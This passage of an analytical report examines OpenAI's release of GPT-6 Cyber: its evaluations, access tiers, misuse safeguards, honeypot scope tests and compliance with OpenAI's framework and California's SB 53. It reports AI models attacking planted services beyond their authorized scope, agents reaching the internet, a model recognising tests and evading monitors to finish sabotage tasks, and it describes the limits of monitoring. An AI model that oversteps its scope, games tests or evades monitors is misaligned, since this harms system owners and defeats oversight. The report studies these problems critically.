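The Linux study also gave models more freedom to choose their targets than FrontierCyber does. OpenAI's agents could look anywhere in an enormous body of code, and a success counted wherever they found it. Irregular's challenges fix both the target and the objective, so a model cannot move on to something weaker when it meets a strong defence. An attacker who wants access to any Linux server has the same freedom as OpenAI's agents, but one who wants a particular bank's data is closer to the situation Irregular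 tests. Irregular's test is therefore the better guide to whether a model can defeat a chosen hardened target, while the Linux study is more useful for judging how many flaws it could find in bulk.

The finding about long tasks may be the most important sign of progress, because some of Irregular's shorter tests can no longer measure improvement. In September, Irregular had already recorded average success rates of 100% for Astra in two categories of short task, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research. Astra was much less reliable on the multi-stage scenarios, so a better model could still score higher on them. OpenAI's second route to Critical also requires sustained work.

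Irregular found the same limit on hardened targets when it tested Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Even with specialist training, the case for GPT-6 Cyber still lacks the outside confirmation that was missing from the case for Astra. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber can defeat many hardened systems therefore still depends heavily on the two trials that its own experts supervised in the summer. The Linux exploits add strong but narrower evidence.

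### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Both studies were meant to help defenders, and their value depends on how many flaws people repair. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) goes further in its headline than OpenAI's own summary, where the company wrote that the system "generated patches" for the 948 flaws. A generated patch is a proposal, which a kernel maintainer has to accept after confirming that it closes the hole without breaking something else. Linux distributors then have to include it in their versions, and administrators have to install the update, often by restarting machines that they would rather keep running.

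OpenAI reports that the Linux maintainers are moving quickly. Reviewing 948 patches at one hour each would take one person about six months of full-time work, and kernel security fixes can take longer. Many maintainers share the work, but they had no more time for it after OpenAI's system sped up the discovery of flaws. The number of exploits is therefore not a count of repairs, despite the study's title.

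Fadilpašić also reported that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which roughly matches the 360 that were not new. Attackers could have learned of these without OpenAI's help, but the model proved that they led to full control of a machine, which gives maintainers a reason to fix them sooner.

Firefox is in a better position because a single organisation controls the browser and can send updates directly to its users. OpenAI gave Mozilla suggested fixes along with the reports, and Mozilla had begun distributing security updates by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

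Publishing a fix creates risk, because anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. Astra had such fixes available in its perfect run on ExploitBench. An attacker with a comparable model could build exploits from new kernel patches and use them on machines whose owners have not yet updated.

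## Who may use GPT-6 Cyber and what limits it

GPT-6 Cyber and the public version of Astra have the same rating, but they need different safeguards. If an ordinary customer asks Astra for an exploit, the model should refuse, and a monitor should block the answer if it doesn't. OpenAI cannot rely on refusals for GPT-6 Cyber, because creating exploits is a large part of its purpose.

The wording of a request rarely shows whether the person asking is honest. In August OpenAI published an example, a request for a complete program that bypasses the protection on a Mac's stored passwords and decrypts a browser's cookies. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, could use such a program to show the client what a thief might take, but a thief could also use it to steal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request even with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

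OpenAI therefore relies on information outside the request. It vets customers, restricts the networks they can use to reach the model, and looks for signs of misuse over time. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its authorized scope, because an honest customer can still do harm if the model attacks the wrong system.

Vetting does not stop a dishonest employee of an approved company, and a network restriction does not stop an intruder already inside that company's network. Monitoring is also harder than it is for Astra. It is a warning sign when a member of the public tries to get Astra to chain several flaws into one exploit, but a GPT-6 Cyber customer may do that every day, so OpenAI has to work out whose system the exploit is meant for.

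### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak tiers in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models had often refused requests from many defenders because AI companies wanted to help them without also helping criminals.

Blue is for defence. Its users sort through reported vulnerabilities, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and check that patches work. Red also covers authorised attacks, including penetration testing, exploit development and red teaming, in which a team imitates an attacker to test an organisation's defences.

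Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception.

According to OpenAI's instructions, an individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. The key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps to sign in. It protects against phishing because it will not work on a fake sign-in page, where a user might type a password or texted code. Enrolment also turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI announced the key requirement for 1 September but later gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

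Organisations go through a different process. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, their planned work and the accounts they expect to use. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the potential to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion favours a firm whose findings protect many others over one that protects only itself. That seems sensible, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

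OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, even for approved customers. An administrator has to turn it on for particular employees or projects, and on newer models the user also has to select it for the request. This lets a company's programmers keep the standard safeguards for everyday work while its security team uses the relaxed ones. With earlier models, an API request that did not specify Daybreak received the most permissive tier the customer had. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a general model from October, such a request receives standard safeguards, which is a safer default.

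Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or let outside customers use it. The resale rule is essential to vetting, because an approved firm could otherwise pass the model on to unvetted users. The permission rule is harder to enforce, because OpenAI presumably often has to take a customer's word that a system's owner has agreed to a test.

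The tiers give different access to different models. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
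| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

Blue is therefore less useful with the newest models than it was in August, when it gave defenders a less restricted version of OpenAI's best general model. Within the original GPT-6 family, Blue's benefits correspond to the models' ratings. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI treats as High, but most of them get the same version of Astra as everyone else.

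### How much each tier changes the answers

OpenAI measures the effect of the tiers with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It counts how often a model responds to requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining greater privileges on a machine. OpenAI published these results in August:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
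|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the screening around the model, and Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests. Blue is useful because the screening sometimes blocks ordinary defensive work that Sol would do, but this test contains little or none of that work.

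The big increase comes from the specialist models, which OpenAI trained to accept such requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted 57.3% of advanced requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted 95.0%, so a researcher who switched could expect refusals to fall from more than four in ten requests to one in twenty. Refusals are especially disruptive in long projects, where one refused step can delay all the work that depends on it. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. SpecterOps was an early customer and OpenAI chose the quotation, so his comment is weak evidence about other customers, but it fits defenders' earlier complaints.

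The completion rate shows how much protection OpenAI gives up when it approves a Red customer, though it isn't relevant to the Critical rating. Sol refused almost every advanced request, so other safeguards rarely had to act, while GPT-5.6-Cyber refused one in twenty.

### The conditions for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers, as Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported. Red approval is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An organisation that wants the model has to meet several further conditions:

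- OpenAI must approve it for GPT-6 Cyber specifically and verify that it has the required security setup.
- Its staff can use the model only in Codex or through the API. Daybreak also works in ChatGPT, and Amazon's cloud service offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, but neither is among the routes OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Cyber.
- By default, API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved for that customer.
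- An API project with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers, must also use an automated misuse check called Private Safety Processing.

The network condition uses an allowlist, a list of internet addresses from which OpenAI accepts the customer's requests. Programs identify themselves to the API with a secret key, which people sometimes leak by accident, for example by publishing it with their code. With the allowlist, someone who finds the key can't use the model unless they also send requests through the customer's network. The allowlist does not restrict which systems the customer or the model can attack.

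The rule about physical security keys applies to individual accounts, and individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI instead requires Red organisations to use single sign-on, where staff use one company login for all their work accounts, and to enforce multi-factor authentication on it. This appears looser, since some forms of multi-factor authentication use codes that attackers can trick people into revealing. OpenAI was stricter with GPT-5.5, for which it says organisations that did not use OpenAI's account protections had to attest that their single sign-on was resistant to phishing. Red customers also go through separate onboarding, which may add similar requirements.

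GPT-6 Cyber is also expensive. OpenAI charges $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, more than it charges for the general GPT-6 models. The price could matter to a hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software, though it would hardly discourage a government or a rich criminal group. OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders on its *Daybreak* page, which should help those who can get approval.

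Operators of critical infrastructure get their own Red group. There is a good argument for giving them early access, because power companies and water utilities often run old equipment that they cannot easily replace or take offline for repairs, so they need to learn about flaws well before attackers do. But mistakes are also more dangerous on this equipment, because an agent that strays outside its scope in a power company's network could interrupt the electricity supply.

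### How far access has widened

On 5 November OpenAI said that it was opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to all customers in the Red tier and that GPT-6 Cyber would reach them over the coming weeks. By the end of the month, all Red organisations were eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It may have approved more organisations for GPT-6 Cyber in the meantime.

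OpenAI also made limited progress in widening access to Astra. According to Riley, OpenAI had announced that it was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. About two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that only Red customers could get Astra with fewer refusals and that it was still working on extending this to Blue. By 30 November, Blue users could also get Astra with fewer refusals, but only within organisations that already had Red. Independent researchers could use Astra only with the public safeguards.

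Expanding access slowly is reasonable for a model that found working exploits for nearly a thousand Linux flaws. Every new customer adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts that someone might steal. But the restrictions also exclude people who have to deal with what the model finds. Many open-source maintainers work alone or in informal groups with no company supporting them. They can apply for Blue and get GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but Sol is weaker than the model that writes the reports they receive.

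### Monitoring without keeping the data

Security firms have good reason to want Zero Data Retention. Their prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems, and stored prompts of this kind would be valuable to a thief. Zero Data Retention also keeps customer content out of the logs that OpenAI normally uses to monitor for abuse.

This makes misuse harder to detect, especially when an attacker splits an operation into many small requests. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It explained that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluated each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several.

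Private Safety Processing automatically looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. Within three months, OpenAI had made it a requirement for using GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention.

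The requirement closes an important gap, because without it the customers with the most dangerous model could also have been the hardest to monitor. Its weakness is that signals containing little information about a conversation make it hard for OpenAI to tell whether an alarm is real. This is a bigger problem for GPT-6 Cyber than for a general model, because so much legitimate work with it resembles an attack. OpenAI will interrupt honest testers if it acts on every signal, but waiting for more information gives a real attacker more time.

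### What stays blocked

OpenAI lists blocking high-risk activity among GPT-6 Cyber's protections in its release announcement, and its help pages state that some safeguards can apply even with Red. The company's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids customers from compromising a system without permission or exceeding the permission they have. Because the policy depends on permission rather than technique, an exploit that is acceptable on a client's test server can be abusive on a neighboring server the customer has no permission to test.

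OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.5. It said that model's safeguards still blocked trusted users from using it for credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, hiding from defenders, or keeping access to a machine after breaking in. Some of these restrictions would interfere with work in the Red tier, because a red team may have permission to do several of those things. For example, a simulated attack that makes no attempt to hide tests only part of a company's defences. OpenAI would have to relax such blocks for GPT-6 Cyber or accept that the model cannot do some of the work the tier is supposed to cover.

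### How Anthropic and Google handle the same problem

OpenAI's main competitors have also restricted their strongest cybersecurity capabilities to vetted users. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also used classifiers to detect misuse, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter of the model's system card. Riley reported that Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three access tiers in October 2026, a week after Google had launched its Gemini 4 Argon model with vetted defenders first. OpenAI's arrangement also has three levels in practice, because GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval on top of Red. The clearest difference is in data retention. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios,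 while OpenAI lets eligible customers avoid retention if they accept automated checks. Retaining data gives investigators more to examine after an alarm, but it also leaves more data that could be stolen.

### The ExploitGym Honeypot test

Vetting and monitoring mainly protect against dishonest customers. OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym Honeypot to find out whether GPT-6 Cyber would keep to its limits while working for an honest one. A honeypot is a decoy that looks like an attractive target. The test places a difficult exploitation task beside supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into, like the trap OpenAI had set for Astra in September. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation.

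The temptation resembles the one that led to the Hugging Face breach in July. Testers can face a similar one in ordinary security work. For example, a tester may have permission to attack one web application that shares a network with a badly protected payroll server. Breaking into the payroll server might be the quickest way to reach the goal, but nobody has given permission for that.

When OpenAI ran the test without its deployment safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07% of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, according to Riley. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it ran the test with the instructions.

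The violation rate per run fell nearly eightyfold, from 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber to 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation passes one half after 13 runs of the older model and about 1,000 runs of the newer one.

A customer that scans a large codebase with many agents could reach a thousand runs in one project, and OpenAI has to consider the runs of all its customers together. A real project may contain fewer temptations than the test, which would make violations rarer. But real agents may not act independently. In July, agents shared what they had discovered, so one agent's violation made others more likely.

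The 0.07% figure is also less precise than it looks. One violation in about 1,400 runs would produce it, and the true rate could then plausibly be as high as 0.4%, or 40 violations in 10,000 runs. If OpenAI instead saw seven violations in 10,000 runs, the plausible range would be much narrower, from about three to 14 violations per 10,000. Even a rate of 0.4% would be a clear improvement on GPT-5.6-Cyber.

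### Why zero observed violations is not zero risk

The result with safety instructions depends even more on the number of runs. If a test finds no violations in *n* independent runs, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by a common rule of thumb. After 1,400 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 0.2%, which is higher than the 0.07% OpenAI measured without instructions.

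There were too few runs to rule out that the instructions had no effect. A model that violates its scope in 0.07% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 1,400 runs without a violation. Its chance of getting through 10,000 is less than 0.1%, so 10,000 runs without a violation would be strong evidence that the instructions work. AISI's simulations give another reason to think they help, since Astra attacked outside projects far less often when its instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

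Running the honeypot test more times would not show how GPT-6 Cyber behaves in other situations. Astra avoided the planted services in OpenAI's September test but still overstepped in AISI's simulations. GPT-6 Cyber comes from Astra, so it could have a similar weakness despite its low rate on the honeypot test. Socket criticised OpenAI for leaving independent findings such as AISI's out of the launch announcement, which instead reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

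The results for different models are also difficult to compare. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, which had attacked the planted services in 55.4% of runs in September. A rate of 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber would mean that it attacked them about a tenth as often as Sol, even though OpenAI had trained it to refuse less. That is possible, but the tasks, instructions or scoring may well have changed between September and November. Comparing GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-6 Cyber is more useful because OpenAI reported those two results together.

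OpenAI has used this kind of test repeatedly. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes a honeypot placed beside difficult ExploitGym problems. Using similar tests on each new model makes progress easier to track, but OpenAI may also get better at training models to pass this kind of test without making them equally careful elsewhere.

GPT-6 Cyber may also have inherited Astra's tendency to suspect that it is being tested. The honeypot could easily trigger that suspicion, because a very hard task surrounded by unusually weak services looks contrived. If GPT-6 Cyber avoids the services because it recognises a trap, the 0.07% rate is weak evidence of what it would do on a customer's network.

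OpenAI addressed this problem when it revised Astra's system card on 9 September, six days after publishing it. It wrote that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider its results together with the remaining failures, the evidence that Astra recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. This was a fair answer to the criticism, and the same caution should apply to GPT-6 Cyber. Measurements from customers' real work would be better evidence, because a model has less reason to suspect a test there.

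Technical barriers work regardless of what a model believes about its situation. A model that cannot connect to the payroll server cannot attack it, whether it is careless or suspects a trap. In August OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to set permissions in Codex that enforce the authorized scope, and to test regularly whether their sandboxes work. But customers have to set up these barriers themselves, and a tester examining a live company network cannot always isolate the model from everything outside the permitted scope.

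## Whether the release keeps to OpenAI's own rules

On the face of it, OpenAI broke its own rules twice. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. Eleven months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber with that rating, when Astra had already been on general sale for about two months. The Preparedness Framework also still contains an instruction to halt development at this level.

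The release itself probably did not break OpenAI's own rules. The 2023 rules barred deployment above a fixed score, but since April 2025 OpenAI has been free to release a model at any level if it judges the safeguards good enough. Axios' description fits the 2023 rules better than those in force when Axios published it.

The instruction to halt development is harder to dismiss, and a Critical rating brings several other duties with it.

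### The requirements one by one

In the table, "shown" means people outside OpenAI have confirmed the point, or can check it from public documents or by using the product. "Asserted" means outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for it. "Undisclosed" means OpenAI has not published the document that would settle the matter.

| Requirement | Public record on GPT-6 Cyber | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the capability and assign a level | OpenAI published the rating and its main scores; Irregular ran separate tests | Shown |
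| Publish test results and safeguards | OpenAI issued a system card with the model | Shown |
| Specify safeguard and security standards for Critical models | OpenAI has listed controls since August, but has not added a Critical standard to the framework | Undisclosed |
| Protect the model during development | OpenAI describes isolation, encryption and monitoring for Astra-based models | Asserted |
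| Have safeguards against misuse before release | Customers can see the vetting and network limits; only OpenAI can judge whether they are enough | Existence shown, sufficiency asserted |
| Have safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI reports very few violations in its honeypot test | Asserted |
| Give the Safety Advisory Group a Safeguards Report | OpenAI keeps these reports internal | Undisclosed |
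| Obtain a decision from leadership | The release implies approval | Asserted |

None of this is a clear breach of OpenAI's rules. But for most steps, outsiders can confirm only that OpenAI took them, and have to trust the company that it did them well enough. The release doesn't show that the Safety Advisory Group approved it, because OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's approval.

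### The missing Critical standard

The instruction to halt applies until OpenAI has specified a standard of protection for Critical models. OpenAI had expected to add one to the framework in time, but it did not do so for Astra, and it released GPT-6 Cyber two months later under the same text.

OpenAI instead announced controls as it introduced them. On 7 August, it listed several, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". It paused only the Astra work that did not meet them.

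On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until a standard existed. OpenAI could answer that the list was the standard, and that at that point it only suspected that the model was Critical. That answer is defensible, because the framework doesn't say what a standard has to contain. But it makes the halting rule very weak, because a company could then satisfy the rule by naming kinds of control, without stating how strong each must be or what would prove that it works. Such a rule will never delay anything for more than a day or so. The pauses in August lasted longer because OpenAI chose to wait for its new environments.

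Later statements suggest that OpenAI was still working out its requirements after Astra's release. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), eWeek had already interpreted OpenAI's August promise to rewrite the framework as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", offered some initial guidelines, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

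OpenAI published more concrete rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and release to customers in turn. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

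An automatic stop is a real improvement. OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, before the Hugging Face breach, but the tests went on for weeks because nobody understood what the warnings meant. The 35 seconds are counted only from the order to stop. OpenAI's targets allow up to half an hour for an alert to arrive and another half hour for staff to rule out a false alarm, so in most cases deciding to stop will still take longer than stopping.

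This is the closest OpenAI has come to a Critical standard, and it includes at least one number that an outsider could test. But OpenAI published it 13 days after releasing GPT-6 Cyber, so it can't show what leadership required of that model.

### OpenAI's case for releasing it

To approve GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's leadership had to conclude that the remaining risk was small enough. For misuse, OpenAI relies mainly on the argument that the people with access are trustworthy, which the framework allows. That argument is reasonable for a small group of security firms that OpenAI knows by name, but it gets weaker as the company adds organisations.

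OpenAI relies first on training and second on monitoring to guard against misalignment. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI conceded that the monitoring had become less dependable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text.

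GPT-6 Cyber comes from Astra and may well share the weakness. OpenAI's case for it therefore depends more on the model's restraint, and the evidence for that restraint comes from tests that the model might be able to distinguish from real use. The framework permits this because OpenAI needs only one sound argument for each path to harm. But there is less other protection if the training worked less well than it appeared to.

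OpenAI also has a broader argument about timing. When it opened the Daybreak tiers in August, it said it wanted trusted defenders to have frontier models "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The flaws in Linux and Firefox existed before GPT-6 Cyber found them. If attackers will have a comparable model in a year, each month the release is delayed leaves defenders one month less to repair such flaws.

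This is a good reason to give the model to defenders, but it doesn't quite meet the framework's test, which is about remaining risk and not benefits. Restated in terms of risk, the argument is that GPT-6 Cyber may prevent more severe harm than it makes possible, because it helps fix vulnerabilities. That depends on how quickly maintainers install the fixes and how well OpenAI keeps the model from people who would misuse it. Nobody has published an estimate of either that would settle the question. The argument is at least consistent with OpenAI's decision to release the model to a select group first, since a company that mainly wanted sales would be unlikely to start that way.

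### What critics have said about the ratings

There is little published criticism of the two Critical ratings, and most of it concerns the evidence. Bot Mutiny objected that every figure in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber came from OpenAI's own tests, and that the company had rated the model on its own scale. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) made the milder point that the Linux and Firefox totals are results the company reported from its research and do not measure how often the model succeeds in general. Socket's complaint that the launch announcement left out outside findings concerned Astra.

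Bot Mutiny's objection is slightly overstated, because Mozilla assigned the severity ratings for the Firefox flaws and Irregular tested the model on systems that OpenAI did not choose. But it is right about the results that matter most for the rating. OpenAI's experts supervised the two successful attacks on hardened targets, and Irregular saw no success of that kind.

Self-assessment is a bigger problem for the safeguards than for the rating. OpenAI wrote the threshold and ran most of the tests, but it put its models at the strictest level available, the opposite of what one would expect from a lenient assessor. Its later judgement of the safeguards allowed it to sell the models. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to be lenient at that stage, and the public has the least information about it because the Safeguards Report is private.

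In its October paper, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Until they can, the only outside pressure on OpenAI to follow its framework comes from the law and from the assessors it gives access to.

### SB 53 and the Midas Project complaint

The Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary document, and OpenAI can still rewrite it. But since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

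SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so California might be able to punish OpenAI for breaking its rule about Critical models, but could not punish the company for having a lax rule.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at the High level. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but pointed to the model's system card, where it had said the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to operate on its own for long periods.

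The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under the law, a company need only choose its own safety plan, follow it and describe it honestly, and it can change the plan when necessary.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The framework applies the requirement to High cyber capability and does not list long-range autonomy as a further condition. OpenAI bases its reading on the reason given for the rule, which does mention acting alone for long periods, so its account of what the rule was meant to say is plausible. But if a company can explain after the fact what its rules meant, in the same document that announces the release, a law that requires it to follow those rules leaves it a great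 deal of freedom.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public result seems to have followed by early December 2026.

OpenAI could not use its February defence for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that the framework requires safeguards even for internal use "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". GPT-6 Cyber is a specialist model made from Astra, so it presumably meets both conditions too.

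OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May document on legal requirements, now raises a different difficulty by stating that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond those requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for "severe harm" is thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

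If someone complained about GPT-6 Cyber under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that the state cannot enforce promises found only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the one to halt development. The Attorney General could respond that OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that it and the newer document "together" set out its practices. It is not obvious who would win, so although SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a plan and follow it, the rules for Critical models may not be legally enforceable.

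### What outside assessors can check

When OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, it promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing the model. Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research then tested it, and OpenAI's system card also includes the institute's evaluation of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Judging whether OpenAI's safeguards as a whole are good enough for release is a separate task that requires access to the company's internal evidence.

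OpenAI's embedded assessors might be able to do some of that job. In mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside models. None of them specialises in breaking into software as Irregular does, so they seem unlikely to settle whether OpenAI's two hardened targets count as "many". They could be very useful on misalignment. Because Astra's reasoning was harder to read, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading what they write, which is close to what Transluce and Goodfire do.

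How much assessors can check compliance depends on their scope. An assessor that can read the Safeguards Report, inspect monitoring logs and watch a stop order take effect could move several entries in the table from "asserted" to "shown". One that only receives a model to test would add little to what Irregular and the institute already provide. Redactions matter too, because the details OpenAI has the best reasons to withhold, such as the names of unpatched products, are often the ones a sceptic would want.

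The agreements came after GPT-6 Cyber's release, so they could not have been part of the case for releasing it. They also don't change who makes decisions under the framework. Outsiders may be able to report that a safeguard is inadequate, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

### What the top level can still distinguish

OpenAI published safety documents for new or updated general models on 22 September, 7 October, 26 October and 17 November. With releases this frequent, a two-level scale soon can't distinguish between the strongest models.

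OpenAI treated the cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High, which separated them from the flagship and affected both safeguards and access. Both are newer than Astra, but that was not enough to make them Critical.

Whether GPT-6.1 Terra belongs at Astra's level is less clear. OpenAI covered it in an addendum to Astra's system card, but that does not imply that it shares Astra's rating, because the company had also put GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to that card.

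GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company now tests for different levels in different fields. It lists evaluations for High in AI self-improvement, for both High and Critical in biology, and only for Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity. A Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra would be unsurprising, because a lower one would mean that OpenAI's flagship had lost abilities its predecessor had in September.

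OpenAI gives most approved defenders a less restricted GPT-6 Sol, but reserves the less restricted versions of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra for its most tightly vetted customers. It would probably treat GPT-6.2 Sol this way if that cheaper model had reached the Critical threshold, though it may simply be cautious with anything new. If cheaper models do reach Critical, the rating will still be useful, because it will mark that a capability that needed the most expensive model in September has become available at a lower price.

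The rating no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-6 Cyber the same rating, yet it sells Astra to the public and makes organisations apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. The access rules now show a difference that a higher rating level would have shown. OpenAI could restore some of that distinction when it rewrites the framework, for instance by adding a threshold for models that outside testers see defeat fully hardened targets, or for models that carry out complete attacks on defended organisations.

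A new threshold would matter because reaching a level triggers new obligations. When a model moves from High to Critical, OpenAI has to strengthen its protections during development, and everyone can see that it has to. If OpenAI replaces a Critical model with a much stronger one, the framework still requires safeguards that match the risk, but the public gets no signal of the change. OpenAI then compares the two models' risks in the Safeguards Report, which outsiders cannot read.
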